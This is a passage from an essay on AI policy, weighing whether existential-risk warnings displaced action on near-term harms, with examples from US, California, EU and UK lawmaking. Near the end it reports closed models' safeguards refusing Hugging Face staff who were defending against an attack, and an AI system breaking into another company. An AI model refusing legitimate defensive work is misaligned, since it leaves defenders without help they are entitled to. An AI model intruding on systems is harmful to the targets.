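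The events of 2025 are hard to reconcile with "lock-in", because being close to power did not turn warnings about existential risk into policy. Bareis and colleagues cite Musk's alliance with Trump, and Vance's ties to Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, as signs that concern about existential risk had reached the centre of American power. But Trump revoked Biden's safety order, and Vance dismissed worry about safety in his best-known speech on AI. In his lectures, Thiel presented people who warn of catastrophe as the danger.

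Lawmakers in California and the EU dealt with both kinds of harm. Around the time he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including some on deepfakes and the labelling of AI-made content. In the autumn of 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53, he signed a law on companion chatbots, prompted partly by the deaths of teenagers. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, regulates AI used in hiring and policing, and sets duties for developers of the most powerful models.

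The criticism is stronger in two other cases. Britain's institute dropped bias from its work and kept catastrophic risks, though ministers cited national security, not extinction, as the reason. The federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe also concentrate on the most advanced models, not on software that screens job applicants. But in 2019 members of Congress first proposed a law to make companies check automated decisions for bias, and it had failed to pass long before the *Statement on AI Risk*. The warnings can't have caused that failure, although they could have made it easier to ignore afterwards.

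A speculative harm can also become real quickly. In 2024 the idea of an AI system breaking into another company was still hypothetical. By late 2026 Jacobs could cite a real case, and the SAFE AI Act's rules on liability and incident reporting would apply to such accidents. But the attack on Hugging Face caused nothing like the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and limits on the growth of capabilities are still aimed at a future danger.

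Safeguards designed for future dangers can cause problems now. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models to fight off the attack, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. He regards the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries as a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. A law that made every capable model refuse such requests would protect some targets but leave others defenceless, unless it also gave defenders a way to get access.
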